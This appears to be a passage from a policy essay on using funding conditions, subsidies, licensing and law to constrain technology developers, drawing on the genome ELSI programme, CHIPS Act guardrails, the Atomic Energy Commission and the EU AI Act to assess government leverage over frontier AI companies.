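Critics soon complained that the programme had little influence on policy. Its working group could commission studies and advise officials, but had no authority to regulate genetic tests. The title of a paper on the programme in the Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) included the question "A Missed Opportunity?" The following year the head of the genome institute appointed a committee to evaluate the programme. The ELSI Evaluation Committee's *Report of the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* recommended a separate advisory body on genetics and public policy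 in the health secretary's office, apparently because a research programme couldn't do that job alone. Hoke, however, reported in *Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates* that the office's influence on decision-makers was growing.

Research can inform a limit, but someone other than the researchers has to impose it. ELSI researchers studied genetic discrimination from the programme's early years, but Congress didn't pass a law against it by health insurers and employers until 2008, eighteen years after the programme began.

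The genome project's funding of ethics research resembles the proposal to reserve a share of public compute for AI safety research. Five per cent of the $434 million in Genesis grants would be about $22 million, more than the government gives CAISSI in a year. AI safety researchers might influence their field more directly than the genome project's ethicists did, because they can produce tools for developers, such as better ways to find malicious documents in training data, although developers could still ignore these tools.

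### Chip factories and China

The CHIPS Act's conditions are the closest precedent for bargaining with large technology companies. A chipmaker that accepts a subsidy under the act may not make a significant deal to expand chip production in China or another country of concern for ten years after the award. It also faces limits on joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign organisations. NIST, which houses the programme, notes exceptions for existing factories. If a company breaks the terms, the Department of Commerce can reclaim the whole award, however small the expansion.

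The department tried to close two gaps in the ban. The ban covers other companies in the recipient's corporate group, so a chipmaker can't avoid it by expanding through a subsidiary. *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (Federal Register, 2023) also requires a company to notify the department of any planned expansion, even if it believes an exception applies, so that officials can judge the plan before construction starts.

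The Commerce Department settled the main rules for the CHIPS Incentives Program before spending the money. At a congressional hearing in September 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised that no application would be approved until the limits were final, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Commerce Finalizes National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Incentives Program* (2023). The department published them within a week. In December, it revised its definition of "material expansion", the term the ban depends on, in another Federal Register notice. AI funders could also settle their main rules before spending money, although a chip factory's capacity is easier to define than a dangerous model.

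It is too early to say whether the ban has worked. The first large awards date from 2024, so most of the ban's ten years are still to come. If companies stay out of China, export controls will be part of the reason, because the United States had restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment there before it paid any subsidies.

The US government has already renegotiated other terms with Intel. When the government took its stake in August 2025, Intel announced that the deal would remove the clawback and profit-sharing provisions on $2.2 billion it had already received. The revised agreement also dropped project milestones but kept limits on expansion in certain countries. The CHIPS Act requires those limits, which may be why they remained. Officials can more easily give up terms they chose themselves when the government wants something else from a company.

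The department expected most awards to chipmakers to cover only 5% to 15% of a project's capital cost. Companies accepted the conditions anyway, presumably because they valued the subsidy more than the expansion they gave up. An AI company might also accept conditions if the government offered enough. Checking compliance would be harder, though, because a developer can give a prohibited customer access to a model in minutes, while a new chip factory takes years to build and is difficult to hide.

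### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission had more leverage than any of these funders. A 1954 law let American companies own nuclear reactors and gave the commission two jobs: encouraging nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. The commission paid for research and helped companies develop early reactors. It also controlled the reactor fuel, which companies couldn't own until 1964. Nobody could build or run a commercial reactor without the commission's permission, and it could suspend or revoke a licence if an operator broke the rules. From 1957 the government limited the industry's liability for a nuclear accident and promised to cover most of the damages up to that limit.

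The weakness was in how the commission used this power. In 1956 its safety advisers reported that they had too little evidence to be sure that Fermi 1, a proposed reactor near Detroit, could run without endangering the public. The commission approved construction two months later and at first withheld the report from the public. Labour unions challenged the decision, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

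The commission judged its own success partly by how many reactors companies built, so a strict safety decision could count against it. Its two jobs didn't always conflict, and its staff included serious safety experts. But by the early 1970s, hearings on emergency cooling systems had revealed that some of its own experts doubted its safety standards.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspection, while another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over most of the research and promotion. But after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator. Separation can also make a regulator too cautious, since people will blame it for an accident but rarely for preventing a power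 station from being built.

Governments are now putting the promotion and testing of AI in the same departments. CAISSI, whose full name includes "Advancing Innovation", is part of a department that promotes American industry. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is responsible for both UK AISI and the Sovereign AI unit. The conflict between the two jobs is milder than it was at the Atomic Energy Commission because these testers can't license or block a model. If legislators give the testers that power, legislators would have a good reason to move it out of the departments that invest in AI companies.

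### The European Union

The European Union funds AI while limiting its use by law. Its "AI factories" give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers and technical advice, and the planned gigafactories would be much larger. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or building a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

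An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed some of the EU's limits on AI and added others. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as AI that companies use to select job applicants and AI that controls safety features in machines. The first of these duties had been due to apply six days after the amendment took effect. From 2 December 2026, the law also prohibits AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented to them.

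The AI Act's limits are mostly separate from public funding. A company must obey the act whether or not it has received public money, and the act doesn't make access to public compute depend on compliance. The EU's standard research grant agreement links the two in a general way, by requiring recipients to follow applicable law and ethical principles. The funder can reduce or end a grant if they don't, which may be a useful extra penalty for a start-up that depends on grants. But the agreement is a weak substitute for a condition written for AI, because it doesn't require recipients to pass a safety test before using public compute.

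The terms of access to public supercomputers matter most during development, because the EU's AI Act generally doesn't cover research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters use. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have some earlier duties, such as notifying the European Commission when a model passes a compute threshold. But for many projects on these supercomputers, the access terms could be the only AI-specific limits during training.

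It was also easier for the EU to postpone the high-risk duties because its funding for compute didn't firmly depend on them taking effect. If it had, postponing the duties would have delayed the spending too, and companies hoping to use the new machines would have had a reason to oppose the postponement.

Governments face some of the same limits. The AI Act heavily restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, though it allows exceptions for serious crimes and threats. It does not cover AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. Each member state decides how far its authorities can be fined, so a police force that breaks the rules may face a much smaller penalty than a company would.

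The fines give the EU far more leverage over frontier developers than the compute does. A company with €100 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €7 billion for a prohibited practice, more than a third of the value of the gigafactory programme. It would still face that risk if it turned down EU funding, and leaving the European market to avoid it would usually cost much more than refusing a grant.

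### When conditions bind

Conditions work best when the people they restrict can't easily replace the money. The recombinant DNA rules were effective in universities because biologists relied on federal grants. The gain-of-function ban also depends on scientists needing federal money, so like the DNA rules, it is weaker where they have other funders. Frontier AI companies raise most of their money privately, so the government has much less leverage over them.

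The chip subsidies are a partial exception to this rule, because a government that pays only a small part of the cost can still obtain a promise. Whether the company keeps the promise depends on what it expects to lose by breaking it. If a developer must repay a $1 billion award when it is caught breaking a condition, and the government detects half of all breaches, the expected penalty is $500 million. That would outweigh a breach worth $300 million to the company, but not an early model release worth $2 billion. A government could check more often, raise the penalty or pay the award in stages, but the sums at stake in frontier AI may still exceed any penalty it could attach to a grant.

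Government contracts could provide some of the missing leverage. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the pressure came mainly from the supply-chain label, because it also bound other contractors. A safety rule could similarly require government suppliers to use AI only from developers that had passed published tests. Congress would need to define the tests carefully, or officials could use the rule to punish a company they disliked.

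Electricity and permits are harder to replace than cash when a company needs them quickly. A government could offer faster grid connections or federal land only to developers that accepted inspections, secure testing and limits on dangerous uses. This leverage also weakens once the data centre is running. A lease with regular renewal dates would preserve more control than a one-off permit, and fines could deal with smaller breaches. Companies could still avoid the terms by generating their own electricity or building in another country, and the officials who approve power lines would need help from AI testers to judge whether a developer had complied.

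Only law can cover a developer that wants nothing from the government. Law can also limit the government itself, which a minister has little reason to do in a funding agreement. But if funding conditions succeed, legislators may feel less need to act. In 1977 Congress considered extending the recombinant DNA rules to private companies but never did. This mattered little, because most companies complied and the danger appeared smaller than scientists had feared. The United States still has no law that covers everyone who does gain-of-function research, twelve years after the government's first funding pause. If frontier AI proves as dangerous as some of its developers fear, a similar gap in the law would exempt the companies whose models pose the greatest risk.
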